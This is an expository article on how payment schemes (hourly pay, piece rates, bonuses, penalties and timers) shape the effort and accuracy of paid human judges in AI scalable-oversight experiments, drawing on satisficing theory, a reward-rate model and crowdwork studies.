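# Effort, satisficing and pay among paid judges in AI oversight experiments

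## Paid judges, effort and ability in oversight experiments

An oversight experiment measures how well people can check an AI system's output when they have less knowledge, less time or less access to the facts than the system has. Researchers pay people, called judges, to decide whether an AI's answer or argument is correct, using questions to which the researchers already know the right answer. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, so when people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training will reinforce bad answers.

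Researchers usually treat judges' accuracy in an oversight experiment as evidence of how well people can verify AI output, and the minutes or wages spent on each verdict as evidence of how much time or money verification takes. Both measures also depend on effort, meaning the time and attention a judge chooses to spend on an item, and that choice depends partly on pay.

### A judging session

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave judges five minutes to answer a question about a short story with help from an AI assistant. The chat with the assistant already contained the story, which was about 5,000 words long and would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Since there was no time to read it through, the judge asked the assistant for the relevant passage, searched the text to check that the quotation was real, and perhaps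 reset the conversation and asked again. The judge then picked one of four answers and marked their confidence on a five-step scale. If time ran out first, the software submitted whatever answer the judge had selected. The judge saw the correct answer before moving on. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the judges and paid them at least $20 per hour of active work, with no bonus for correct answers.

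In other experiments, the judge sees a finished AI answer and decides only whether it is right. In debate experiments, an AI model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and the human judge decides after reading both sides.

With the assistant's help, the judges in the story task got 76.8% of questions right on average. Alone they got 48.6%, and the best result from the model by itself was 66.9%. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that people can extract good answers from an unreliable assistant. That inference assumes the judges tried about equally hard in both conditions, which nobody measured. Every judge finished the 100 assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones. That order would understate the assistant's value if judges improved with practice, and overstate it if their effort declined. The evidence that they worked hard is the researchers' own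 impression that all of them made a serious effort, along with several pages of questions and comments from each judge. This is reasonable evidence that the judges weren't answering at random, but much weaker evidence that none of them stopped working on a question too early.

### One point on a curve

A judge's time–accuracy curve, A(t), gives the share of verdicts they would get right if they spent t minutes on each item of a certain kind. For yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally common, the curve starts at chance, 50%, and usually climbs steeply before it flattens. The judge's ability limit, L, is the highest accuracy they can reach given their knowledge, their tools and the time limit. An experiment ordinarily records only one point on the curve, A(t\*), where t\* is the time at which the judge chose to stop. The gap L − A(t\*) is how much more accurate the judge could have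 been.

Two invented judges, Ana and Ben, each check 100 AI answers to statistics problems, half of them wrong. Each spends one minute per answer and gets 70 verdicts right. Ana has never studied statistics, so she relies on spotting contradictions and careless wording. Nine more minutes per answer would raise her score only to 71%. Ben has studied statistics and could score 90% if he spent four minutes redoing each calculation, but he skims each answer and accepts it if it looks fine.

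Ana and Ben have identical rows in the researchers' spreadsheet. A report that people can verify these answers 70% of the time would be about right for Ana but badly wrong for Ben. To do better, Ana needs training, a better tool or a clearer explanation from the AI, while Ben may need only a reason to keep going.

The horizontal axis of the curve stands for minutes of attentive work. Recorded minutes are only an upper bound on these, because a judge can leave a task open for five minutes while answering email.

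Time limits also lower the accuracy judges can reach even with full effort. In the story task, Bowman and colleagues pooled the votes of four unaided judges who had five minutes per story, and the pooled answers were 50.0% correct. The published figure for human teams with no time limit is 93.5%. More pay would probably not have closed much of that gap. In the earlier work that produced the untimed figure, annotators with only 45 seconds to look at the text could not answer reliably, despite strong incentives to be correct. But the timed and untimed figures come from different people, so they don't show how the same judges' accuracy changes with time. Individual judges also vary widely. A fifth judge, whom the researchers left out of the results, scored 89% alone under the same five-minute limit.

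### Satisficing

Ben's behaviour is called satisficing, which means stopping at an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon proposed that people set an aspiration level, the minimum they would find satisfactory, then examine options one after another and take the first that meets it. Economists had assumed that people compare every option and take the best, but Simon saw no evidence that they do this when a choice is at all complex. In his example, a man selling his house decides on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it without waiting to learn what the next buyer would have paid. Simon introduced the word "satisfice" a year later.

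A person's standard for what is good enough can change. Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If that holds for judges in oversight experiments, a judge facing a run of difficult items would come to accept weaker grounds for a verdict on the items where careful checking matters most.

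In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. He proposed that some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer when a good one would take substantial mental work. They may search their memory incompletely or with bias, or not search it at all. He argued that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. One habit he listed was agreeing with whatever assertion a question contains. A judge who accepts the AI's answer because it is on the screen is doing something similar.

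Of the three causes, pay can directly affect only motivation. The causes also make Ana and Ben harder to tell apart, since a judge with low ability finds checking more laborious and so has more reason to stop early. *Satisficing*, a paper on the same behaviour in surveys, reports that it was more common among people with less cognitive sophistication but no more common among people who found the topic unimportant. How important someone finds a topic is only a rough proxy for motivation, and answering a survey question differs from doing a paid verification task. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every judge who stops early lacks motivation.

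Several other behaviours can produce similar data.

Judges can guess after any amount of effort. One may guess at once to save time, and another after ten minutes because nothing they tried worked. Krosnick counts random choice as a form of satisficing, which fits the first judge, but the second has reached the limit of their ability.

Fatigue is a temporary decline in a person's mental or physical condition. It should cause a decline in accuracy over the session, whereas a judge can satisfice at a steady rate from the first item. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for such a decline among people who had each completed at least 100 small image-labelling tasks, and found that their accuracy hardly changed.

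Cheating means breaking the rules of the task, for instance by searching the web when that is forbidden. It tends to raise accuracy, so it can hide the limits of a judge's ability. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, two judges had unaided scores far above everyone else's. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but they thought an unusual talent for trivia and speed-reading was more likely.

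Sensible economy of effort is the hardest of these to separate from satisficing. An economical judge weighs what another minute of checking would earn against the effort it would take, and stops when it is no longer worthwhile. Simon granted that a person who knew both quantities could work out an optimal degree of persistence, but argued that people generally do not know them. A judge, for instance, rarely knows how likely another minute is to overturn a verdict. In principle, a small rise in a bonus should make the economical judge work a little longer, while the satisficing judge should carry on as before unless the money changes their idea of "good enough". The two kinds of judge look the same in the records of a single experiment with a single pay scheme.

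### Payment schemes and recruitment

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from an AI. Of these, 83 offered base pay, 52 offered a bonus, and 47 offered both. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb without explaining them, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

Most such studies use one or more of four pay schemes. Hourly pay compensates judges for their time, however many items they finish. A piece rate is a fixed payment for each item completed. A per-item accuracy bonus adds money for every correct answer. One study in the review paid $2.50 plus $0.05 for each review that the worker labelled correctly. A threshold bonus pays only above a set score. One study paid $1.00 for taking part and another $5.00 to anyone with more than 65% accuracy. Some researchers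 also deduct money for errors, or draw one item at random and pay the bonus if the judge answered it correctly.

A flat fee for a whole session is a piece rate, with the session as the piece, even when the paper quotes it by the hour. One study in the review reported its pay as £3.75 per completion, equal to £7.09 an hour, which implies about 32 minutes of expected work. Because the fee was fixed, a worker who finished in 16 minutes earned about double the hourly figure.

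The recruitment channel adds incentives beyond pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, the people who post tasks can reject submitted work and restrict tasks to workers with high past approval rates, so a worker who answers carelessly may lose future jobs. Prolific is a similar marketplace built for academic studies. On Upwork, clients hire individual freelancers, often for longer and more skilled work, and both sides build public reputations. Data-labelling companies such as Surge AI recruit, train and pay judges for the researchers. Some teams recruit students or staff at their own university, who may care about the research or about what the person running it thinks of them. Judges paid the same $20 an hour can therefore put in quite different amounts of effort depending on how they were recruited.

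### Four measures of checking cost

Checking cost can mean the time per verdict, the pay per verdict, the pay per correct verdict, or the time a judge needs to reach a stated accuracy. Which of two set-ups has the lower checking cost can depend on the measure used.

In a hypothetical example, one team pays professional fact-checkers $30 an hour to judge AI answers without source documents. The fact-checkers stop after two minutes with 90% accuracy, and could never exceed 92% without sources. A second team pays crowd workers $12 an hour and gives them the sources. These workers stop after four minutes with 70% accuracy, but would reach 95% if they read for ten.

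| Measure | Fact-checkers, no sources | Crowd workers, with sources | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per verdict | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | Fact-checkers |
| Pay per verdict | $1.00 | $0.80 | Crowd workers |
| Pay per correct verdict | $1.11 | $1.14 | Fact-checkers |
| Time to reach 95% accuracy | never | 10 minutes | Crowd workers |

Pay per correct verdict, which is pay per verdict divided by accuracy, is a seriously flawed measure because it can favor fast guessing. A judge who tosses a coin every six seconds at $12 an hour costs two cents per verdict and four cents per correct one, far less than either team. Those verdicts would be useless because nobody could tell which half were right. Measuring the time needed to reach a stated accuracy avoids this problem, but it requires knowing how accuracy changes with time, and most experiments provide only one point on that curve.

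By rough estimates, pay per verdict varies widely between real experiments. Hata and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge 50 question-and-answer pairs about images in roughly three minutes, for pay meant to come to $6 an hour, or 0.6 cents per verdict. In the story task of Bowman and colleagues, a judge on the minimum wage who used the full five minutes cost about $1.67 per verdict, or $2.17 per correct verdict with the assistant's help. Pooling the votes of all four judges raised accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%, but raised the cost of a correct answer to about $7.75. A single judge is therefore much cheaper per correct verdict, but the average one in that experiment was not accurate enough for anyone who needs 80% accuracy, unless higher pay would have increased their effort and accuracy.

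## How a payment scheme sets the time a judge spends checking

A bonus for correct answers gives a judge a reason to check carefully. But a judge who is still checking one item isn't earning anything on the next, and under some ordinary pay schemes guessing and moving on earns the most. A simple model of earnings per second helps show when this happens.

### Earnings per second

Suppose a judge earns base pay b for each item and a bonus B if the verdict is correct. Reading the item takes s seconds and does not by itself help the judge decide. The judge then checks for t seconds and is right with probability p(t), which is the time–accuracy curve with the clock started after reading. If there are always more items to judge, average earnings per second are

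R(t) = (b + B·p(t)) / (t + s)

Take a question with two possible answers, a reading time of 15 seconds and the curve

p(t) = 0.5 + 0.4(1 − e^(−t/60))

Suppose a judge who answers straight after reading is right half the time. One minute of checking raises accuracy to 75%, three minutes raise it to 88%, and no amount of checking raises it above 90%. The judge earns 15 cents per item plus 40 cents per correct answer. These pay rates come from a real experiment, but the accuracy figures are invented.

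A judge who guesses immediately earns an average of 35 cents every 15 seconds, or $84 an hour. A judge who checks for one minute earns more per item, 45 cents, but only $21.65 an hour. A judge who checks for three minutes is the most accurate of the three but earns $9.27 an hour, about a ninth as much as the judge who guesses.

### The stopping rule

Checking for longer is profitable as long as it raises R(t), that is, as long as the derivative of R is positive. By the quotient rule, the derivative has the same sign as B·p′(t)·(t + s) − (b + B·p(t)), where p′(t) is the rate at which accuracy is rising. Dividing by t + s gives the rule. The judge should keep checking while

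B·p′(t) > R(t)

The left side is how much the next second on this item adds to the expected bonus. The right side is what a second earns on average, which the judge gives up by staying on the item. The judge's limited resource is time, and the general principle in *Learning to maximize reward rate*, a paper on human and animal decision-making, is that a rational person gets as much as possible out of each unit of a limited resource.

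In the example, the first second of checking raises accuracy by about two-thirds of a percentage point, which is worth 0.27 cents. Moving on is worth 2.33 cents a second, almost nine times as much. Removing the base pay would not help, since a guess would still earn 1.33 cents a second. No increase in the bonus would help either, because a guesser collects half of it after 15 seconds.

Base pay appears only on the right side of the rule. Raising it makes each new item more valuable without changing the value of checking the current one, so the judge should stop earlier. Multiplying all the payments by the same number scales both sides equally and leaves the stopping point unchanged. In this model, doubling every rate therefore doubles the researcher's costs without changing the verdicts.

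### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a wrong answer costs the judge D cents. A guess on a two-option question then earns b + (B − D)/2 on average, and the gap in pay between a right and a wrong answer grows to B + D. With no base pay and a penalty equal to the bonus, a guess earns nothing on average, so the judge has to check to expect any pay.

The best stopping time in the example then solves e^(t/60) = t/60 + 1.25, which gives about 38 seconds and an accuracy of about 69%. With gains and losses of 40 cents, the judge averages 15 cents per item, or $10.20 an hour. If the judge spent three minutes on each item, accuracy would rise to 88%, but earnings would fall to $5.61 an hour. So the penalty stops the judge from guessing but still leaves accuracy 21 points below the ability limit.

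On this curve, with no base pay, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than two-thirds of the bonus. With the 15-cent base and the 40-cent bonus, the penalty has to be more than about 52 cents. Base pay can also cancel the effect of a penalty that would otherwise make checking worthwhile. When the bonus and penalty are both 40 cents, adding 5 cents of base pay per item cuts the best checking time from 38 seconds to 17 and accuracy from 69% to 60%. With 8 cents per item, the judge again does best by guessing immediately.

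A judge should also check each item for longer when items take longer to read, because moving on to a new one takes more time. If each item took a minute to read, the judge facing equal gains and losses should check for 69 seconds and would reach 77%. In an experiment that compares short AI answers with long debates, judges might therefore check the debates for longer, even if debates were no easier to judge.

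### Hourly pay

A judge on an hourly wage earns the same per second whatever they do, so they have no financial motive to guess and move on, or to check carefully. If the session has a fixed length, they have no financial reason to prefer any particular balance between speed and accuracy.

If instead the judge has a fixed pile of items, hourly pay rewards slowness. At $12 an hour, someone who guesses through 100 items finishes in 25 minutes and earns $5. Someone who spends another three minutes checking each item earns $65, and so does someone who spends those three minutes watching television. The television watcher's recorded time would make checking look expensive, but their accuracy wouldn't show what three minutes of checking can achieve. Time limits reduce this problem. Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour in their story task but limited each question to five minutes.

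An hourly wage may also hide a piece rate. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company that charges by the hour may set its workers productivity quotas. With a quota of 40 items an hour, the judge in the example would have 75 seconds to check each one and could reach 79%. A researcher who knew only the hourly rate might mistake that 79% for the judge's own choice, or for a limit on what people can verify.

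Switching to hourly pay doesn't necessarily improve answers. *Quizz* (2015), a study of crowdsourcing through online quizzes, paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents per question plus a bonus based on their total score. The workers kept submitting poor answers, and hourly pay produced similar results. The researchers thought this was because the workers usually didn't know the subject. If so, spending more time on each question would have barely improved their answers, and changing the pay scheme could have had little effect.

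### A limited supply of items

A judge can earn $84 an hour by guessing only if the supply of items is endless, and most experiments give each judge a fixed number. When those run out, each second of the judge's time is worth w, the value of what they could earn or enjoy elsewhere. The judge should then keep checking as long as p′(t) times the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer is greater than w.

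Base pay no longer appears in the rule, because the judge collects it for every item regardless of how long they take. It still affects whether people accept the job. The size of the bonus now matters, because raising the bonus doesn't change w.

Under the 15-cent and 40-cent scheme, a judge who values their time at $6 an hour should now check for 28 seconds and reach 65% accuracy. One who could earn more than $9.60 an hour elsewhere should still guess at once, and one with nothing else to do should keep checking as long as accuracy is still rising. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) make the same point about psychology experiments in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*. When the number of trials is fixed, anyone who wants the largest total reward should be extremely cautious.

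High accuracy is still expensive, because extra checking time adds very little accuracy once accuracy is already high. To make three minutes of checking worthwhile for the judge who values their time at $6 an hour, the researcher would have to raise the bonus from 40 cents to about $5 per correct answer.

### Fear of rejection

Researchers can reject work on Mechanical Turk, so workers may feel that their pay is conditional even when it looks unconditional. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) also observed, in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, that the platform's payment system creates indirect incentives.

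In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested whether fear of rejection makes workers try harder. Workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes in an article for a base payment of 50 cents. The researchers told some of them that finding one mistake would guarantee the payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. The guarantee might also have suggested that one mistake was all the researchers wanted, so fear of rejection may not account for the whole difference.

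In the model, fear of rejection acts as an imagined penalty for wrong answers. With 15 cents per item, 40 cents per correct answer and unlimited items, judges should start checking only if they expect each wrong answer to cost them more than about 52 cents. That is a lot for one verdict, but a rejection that shuts a worker out of better-paid jobs could cost more. Two experiments with the same advertised pay could therefore get different amounts of effort if workers trusted only one of the research teams to approve everything.

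### Minimum viewing times

Some researchers make judges wait before they can answer. Suppose the software in the example requires 60 seconds on each item, including the 15 for reading. The judge can't move on sooner, so spending the other 45 seconds checking doesn't reduce the judge's earnings. It raises accuracy to 71% and the expected bonus by about 8 cents. To earn the most, the judge should answer as soon as the timer ends.

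But a timer can only make a judge wait. A judge who spends the 45 seconds in another browser tab has the same recorded time as one who checks, and is right half the time by guessing. Without a bonus, the judge has no financial reason to use the wait for checking.

The table gives the checking cost in the worked example, assuming the judge always has more items to do. The judge earns 40 cents per correct answer in the first four rows and $12 an hour in the last three. Hourly pay does not determine how the judge behaves, so the behaviour in those last three rows is an assumption.

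| Scheme and behaviour | Time per verdict | Accuracy | Pay per verdict | Pay per correct verdict | Judge's hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15¢ base; guesses at once | 15 s | 50% | 35¢ | 70¢ | $84 |
| 15¢ base, 60 s minimum; checks while waiting | 60 s | 71% | 43¢ | 61¢ | $26 |
| 15¢ base, 60 s minimum; ignores the item | 60 s | 50% | 35¢ | 70¢ | $21 |
| No base, 40¢ penalty; checks for 38 s | 53 s | 69% | 15¢ | 22¢ | $10.20 |
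| Hourly; guesses at once | 15 s | 50% | 5¢ | 10¢ | $12 |
| Hourly, quota of 40 an hour; checks throughout | 90 s | 79% | 30¢ | 38¢ | $12 |
| Hourly; checks for three minutes | 195 s | 88% | 65¢ | 74¢ | $12 |

The penalty scheme seems cheap, at 15 cents for a verdict that is right 69% of the time, but it may be hard to recruit for, since judges lose 40 cents on nearly a third of the items and average little more than $10 an hour. Making up for this with extra pay per item will weaken the incentive to check. Paying the same money as a fee for a session of fixed length would avoid that, because judges couldn't earn the fee faster by hurrying.

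### A timer combined with penalties

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) used several of these devices together. Participants recruited on Prolific read a question about an image, along with an AI model's answer and explanation. They had to decide whether the answer was right without seeing the image, as a blind user might. Each person judged ten answers, five right and five wrong, without knowing the split.

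Participants could respond only after a timer ended. The timer gave them time to read the explanation at 238 words per minute, plus 10 seconds for everything else, or about 25 seconds for a 60-word explanation. They received $2 for the ten items. Each correct verdict added 10 cents to a bonus and each wrong one removed 10 cents, though the bonus could not fall below zero. Choosing "unsure" did not change the bonus.

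The $2 was a flat fee, so it gave people a reason to finish quickly once the timer had ended. Someone who took 40 seconds per item would earn $18 an hour from the flat fee alone. The 20-cent gap between a right and a wrong verdict gave them a reason to keep checking. On the curve from the worked example, the first second of checking would be worth $4.80 an hour, less than the US minimum wage. The real curve for this task is unknown and might be much steeper or almost flat.

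The scheme also didn't make "unsure" worth choosing. A judge whose best guess has even a 51% chance of being right gains slightly, on average, by answering, and a judge whose bonus stands at zero has nothing to lose. A judge who chose "unsure" ten times would earn no bonus, while one who answered ten times by tossing a coin would expect about 12 cents if the floor applied only to the final total, or about 21 cents if it applied after every answer.

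On A-OKVQA, one of the two question sets, participants who saw only the explanation chose "unsure" 8.7% of the time and got 59.1% of their other verdicts right. They accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers. Their verdicts earned them about 17 cents per ten items before any effect of the floor, so almost all of their pay came from the $2 base. Including the base, the researchers paid about 22 cents per item and 40 cents per correct verdict.

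Penalties deter blind acceptance only if judges expect it to lose money. The model answered 69.6% of the larger set of 500 questions correctly, and a participant who guessed that figure would have expected to gain about 4 cents on each answer they accepted blindly. The researchers had chosen a set in which half the answers were wrong, so blind acceptance earned nothing on average.

It is hard to say whether the participants could have done better by trying harder, because the study by He and colleagues did not vary the bonus, the penalty or the timer. It did vary the information participants received. Adding a score that combined how well the explanation matched the image with how well it ruled out other answers raised accuracy to 70.2% under the same pay, while a random score left it at 59.9%. The simplest interpretation is that participants had lacked evidence. But a score is also quick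 to use, so it could help both a judge who is unwilling to study the explanation and one who has already learned all they can from it.

### Judges who do not fit the model

The model assumes that judges know their own time–accuracy curve, but many probably don't. For example, the judge who gains or loses 40 cents per answer might believe that a first reading is enough for 80% accuracy and that further checking could add at most ten points. That judge would answer after the first reading, expecting to earn $57.60 an hour, but would earn nothing on average. A larger penalty might not change this, because the judge doesn't expect to pay it often. Showing the correct answer after each item would be a better remedy.

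People seem to start out too cautious and get closer to the most profitable strategy with practice. Taylor and colleagues had undergraduates judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, in 20 blocks that lasted either one minute or 40 trials. In all three experiments, participants took more time than would have maximised correct answers per minute, then became less cautious over the session. Learning could explain the change, but so could fatigue or boredom.

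There are two reasons to be careful about applying this result to paid judges. The students worked for course credit, not for money per correct answer. The researchers also excluded the 91 of 434 recruits whose accuracy was below 60%. That group probably included anyone who was guessing to finish quickly, as well as people who couldn't see the motion.

A judge may also care about being right. *Of monkeys and men*, a review of research on quick perceptual decisions, describes participants who favoured accuracy over reward per unit of time, and suggests that people may maximise some mixture of the two. Under the 15-cent and 40-cent scheme with unlimited items, a judge who gets a little pleasure from each correct answer should still guess, since guessing produces the most correct answers per hour. A judge who is bothered by mistakes may check instead of guessing, but only if each mistake feels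 as bad as losing about 52 cents. If the supply of items is limited, either feeling would lead the judge to check for longer.

The model also treats p(t) as fixed, so a judge can only choose when to stop, but people can also concentrate harder. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, gave 32 people intervals of 8 to 12 seconds in which to name the ink colours of as many words as they liked while ignoring what the words said. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents and each error cost 1 or 10 cents. Larger penalties made people slower and more accurate, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that larger rewards make people faster and less accurate, but in the experiment they became faster with no loss of accuracy. In the worked example, the model predicts that raising the reward from 40 to 60 cents while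 leaving the penalty at 40 would send the judge back to guessing.

Leng and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people choose how hard to concentrate as well as how much evidence to wait for, and mental strain rises steeply with concentration. In the model, larger rewards lead people to take in evidence faster. If paid judges respond in the same way, a bonus could raise accuracy without increasing the recorded time, and a researcher who measured effort in minutes would miss the change. The experiment is a close test of the earnings model, but naming colours takes about a second, and nobody knows whether people can keep up the extra concentration through an hour of checking AI answers.

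The overall level of pay matters again once a model includes the burden of effort. In Ho and colleagues' model, a worker weighs expected pay against the effort of producing better work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply the same general approach to people who rate AI responses, letting them choose any level of effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) contains a related model in which a rater earns a bonus if a sample of their work passes a test. In models like these, doubling every payment can lead to more effort because the work does not become twice as burdensome.

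Finally, judges may not try to maximise hourly earnings. Hettiachchi and colleagues discuss work by Horton and Chilton, who found that crowd workers responded to price but not to how long a task took, and that many aimed for round payment targets. Workers who ignore time would not consider the $84 an hour in the worked example, and the bonus alone might lead them to check for longer than the model predicts. *Time-varying decision boundaries* raises the possibility that, in experiments that do not tie reward precisely to performance, some participants favour accuracy and others just minimise their time. A judge who wanted only to finish quickly would answer as soon as the software allowed it, under every scheme in the table.

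## When higher pay buys better work and when it does not

Many studies have tested how pay affects crowd workers. Schoenegger and Verheyen report in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* that most of them found money made no difference to data quality. A few found clear improvements. Much of this disagreement is explained by differences in how much the experiments paid, what people had to do to earn the money, and what the work was.

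### More work of the same quality

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial incentives and the "performance of crowds"*, paid people a fixed sum for each task they completed and let them do as many as they liked. One task was to put jumbled images from a traffic camera back in order, which Watts said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* is quite difficult when the traffic is moving slowly. People on higher rates completed more tasks but did not do them any better.

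Mason and Watts proposed that workers anchor on the pay they are offered, using it to judge what the work is worth. In a survey after the task, workers named a fair payment somewhat above what they had received, and those who had received more named higher figures. By this account, someone paid double the rate feels no better paid than anyone else and has no particular reason to take more care.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found signs of anchoring with accuracy bonuses too. They offered 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on top of a base payment of 1 cent per task, and the size of the bonus affected neither effort nor quality. But when workers did two tasks of the same type in a row, raising the bonus for the second task increased both effort and quality, and lowering it reduced both.

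Ho and colleagues suspect that even the 4-cent bonus, which was four times the base payment, was enough to get everyone's best effort. Yin, Chen and Sun had no group without a bonus, so their first result can't rule this out. Their second result counts against it, because workers who improved after a raise can't have been doing their best before.

This affects comparisons between separate groups of judges. If researchers pay one group $15 an hour and another $30, they might find no difference in accuracy even though the judges in the first group would have worked harder after a raise. Changing the same judges' pay partway through the experiment would be a more sensitive test, though the researchers would have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of practice.

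### How large a bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues varied the size of the bonus, the condition for earning it and the type of work. In the proofreading task described earlier, some workers could earn $1 on top of the 50-cent base payment by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus. Just under half of them earned the dollar, so the bonus cost an average of 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents for each additional mistake found.

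In a follow-up experiment, a 50-cent bonus improved the work but a 5-cent bonus did not. A $1 bonus improved it only slightly more than 50 cents did. Across the whole range, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with an average of 1.4 more mistakes found.

A very small bonus may even lead to worse work than no bonus. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which college students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough bonus for correct answers did better than those offered none, but students offered a very small one did worse. One explanation is that a token payment weakens people's own wish to do well, though not all psychologists accept this.

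The way a bonus is awarded can matter as well as its size. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on a rating task with bonuses of only 3 cents on a 30-cent base. Most made little difference. The two best schemes raised the average number of correct answers by almost half an answer from 2.08, according to a summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). In both, the payment depended on how other workers answered the same questions. Thinking about what other people would say may have made workers read more carefully. Paying judges this way in an oversight experiment would be risky, though, because most judges will miss an AI's most persuasive errors, and a judge who caught one would lose money for disagreeing with the rest.

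The proofreaders found about as many mistakes when earning the bonus meant matching 25% of what others had found as when it meant matching 75%. When it meant matching 100%, the bonus produced no clear gain, perhaps because some proofreaders thought it was out of reach and gave up.

The worst version of the bonus offered the dollar for finding five mistakes. The article contained 20, so this was almost the same requirement as 25%, but workers found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those with the 25% target. They also found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus, although Ho and colleagues did not report a test of that difference. They read as far into the article as the others, so they apparently read it less carefully. Workers with a percentage target didn't know how many mistakes there were, so they had to keep looking to be sure they had found enough.

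Threshold bonuses in studies of human judgement can have the same weakness. One scheme described earlier paid $5 to anyone with more than 65% accuracy. A judge who is sure they have passed 65% has no financial reason to check the remaining items, and a researcher could mistake the resulting accuracy for the best that people can do.

### Flat pay as implicit performance pay

Ho and colleagues gave another group of proofreaders an extra dollar regardless of how many mistakes they found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes than the control group, the same gain as among workers who had to earn the dollar. The unconditional dollar cost more for that gain, about 77 cents per additional mistake. Under a simple model of incentives, it should have had no effect, because it didn't depend on quality.

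Ho and colleagues' explanation is the fear of rejection described earlier, since a larger flat payment gave workers more to lose by doing poor work. Ho and colleagues call this implicit performance pay. They suppose that a worker chooses a level of quality q that maximises

U(q) = b·P₁(q) + B·P₂(q) − c(q)

Here b is the base payment and B the bonus. P₁(q) and P₂(q) are the worker's estimates of the chances of receiving each one for work of quality q, and c(q) is the time and effort needed to produce that quality. If the worker is certain to receive the base payment, P₁ equals 1 for every q, and raising b doesn't change the best choice of q. If the worker believes that better work is less likely to be rejected, P₁ rises with q, and raising b makes quality more valuable to the worker. The model also explains the earlier result that workers found fewer mistakes when the researchers guaranteed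 payment for finding just one.

But fear of rejection doesn't explain everything. The published differences between groups imply that an unconditional dollar raised the number of mistakes found by about 1.5 even among workers with that guarantee, who should have had no rejection to fear. Ho and colleagues did not test this comparison, and some workers may not have believed the guarantee. People may also work harder for someone who pays them well.

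A second experiment partly addressed that possibility. Workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. A base payment of $1.50 produced better work than one of 50 cents. A 50-cent base with a surprise gift of $1 produced about the same improvement, so workers weren't responding to the surprise, though they may still have been responding to generous pay. The best results came from workers who had a 50-cent base and could earn another $1 by getting 80% of the pairs right, even though they could earn at most the $1.50 that the higher base guaranteed.

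Flat pay on a platform that allows rejection is a poor stand-in for no incentive, because judges can lose their pay for poor work. If researchers add a bonus and accuracy doesn't change, judges may already have been working carefully to avoid rejection. The same bonus might have a larger effect on judges who know that the researchers will pay them regardless.

### Effort-responsive tasks

Ho and colleagues then offered a $1 bonus for typing out two handwritten passages and for typing out ten five-second recordings of speakers with heavy accents. The bonus made no detectable difference on either task. Ho and colleagues argue that bonuses work only on effort-responsive tasks, where people can produce noticeably better work by trying harder. To check this, they looked at workers who had no bonus and compared the time each one spent, as a rough measure of effort, with the quality of the work.

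| Task | Time and quality without a bonus | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Better than any flat payment |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant relation | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant relation | No significant effect |

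The bonus seems to have failed to improve the two transcription tasks for different reasons. Workers with no bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. On the harder passage alone, the bonus may have raised accuracy slightly, from 92.3% to 93.5%. Workers with no bonus got only 75.4% of the words right in the accented speech, which left plenty of room to improve. But raising the threshold for the bonus from 80% to 85% or 90% made no difference, and the bonus didn't clearly improve accuracy on the difficult words either. These workers were probably close to the limit of their ability, and replaying a recording may not help someone who can't understand the accent.

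Economists had already noticed a similar pattern in the laboratory. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 papers on performance pay and, according to Ho and colleagues, concluded that such pay raised average results on tasks where more effort leads to better performance, such as recalling items from memory, routine clerical work and solving problems.

The figures for the proofreading task also help explain why a 5-cent bonus failed. If each extra minute turns up another 0.42 mistakes, finding 1.3 more takes about three minutes. At $6 an hour, the wage that Ho and colleagues aimed for, three minutes is worth about 30 cents.

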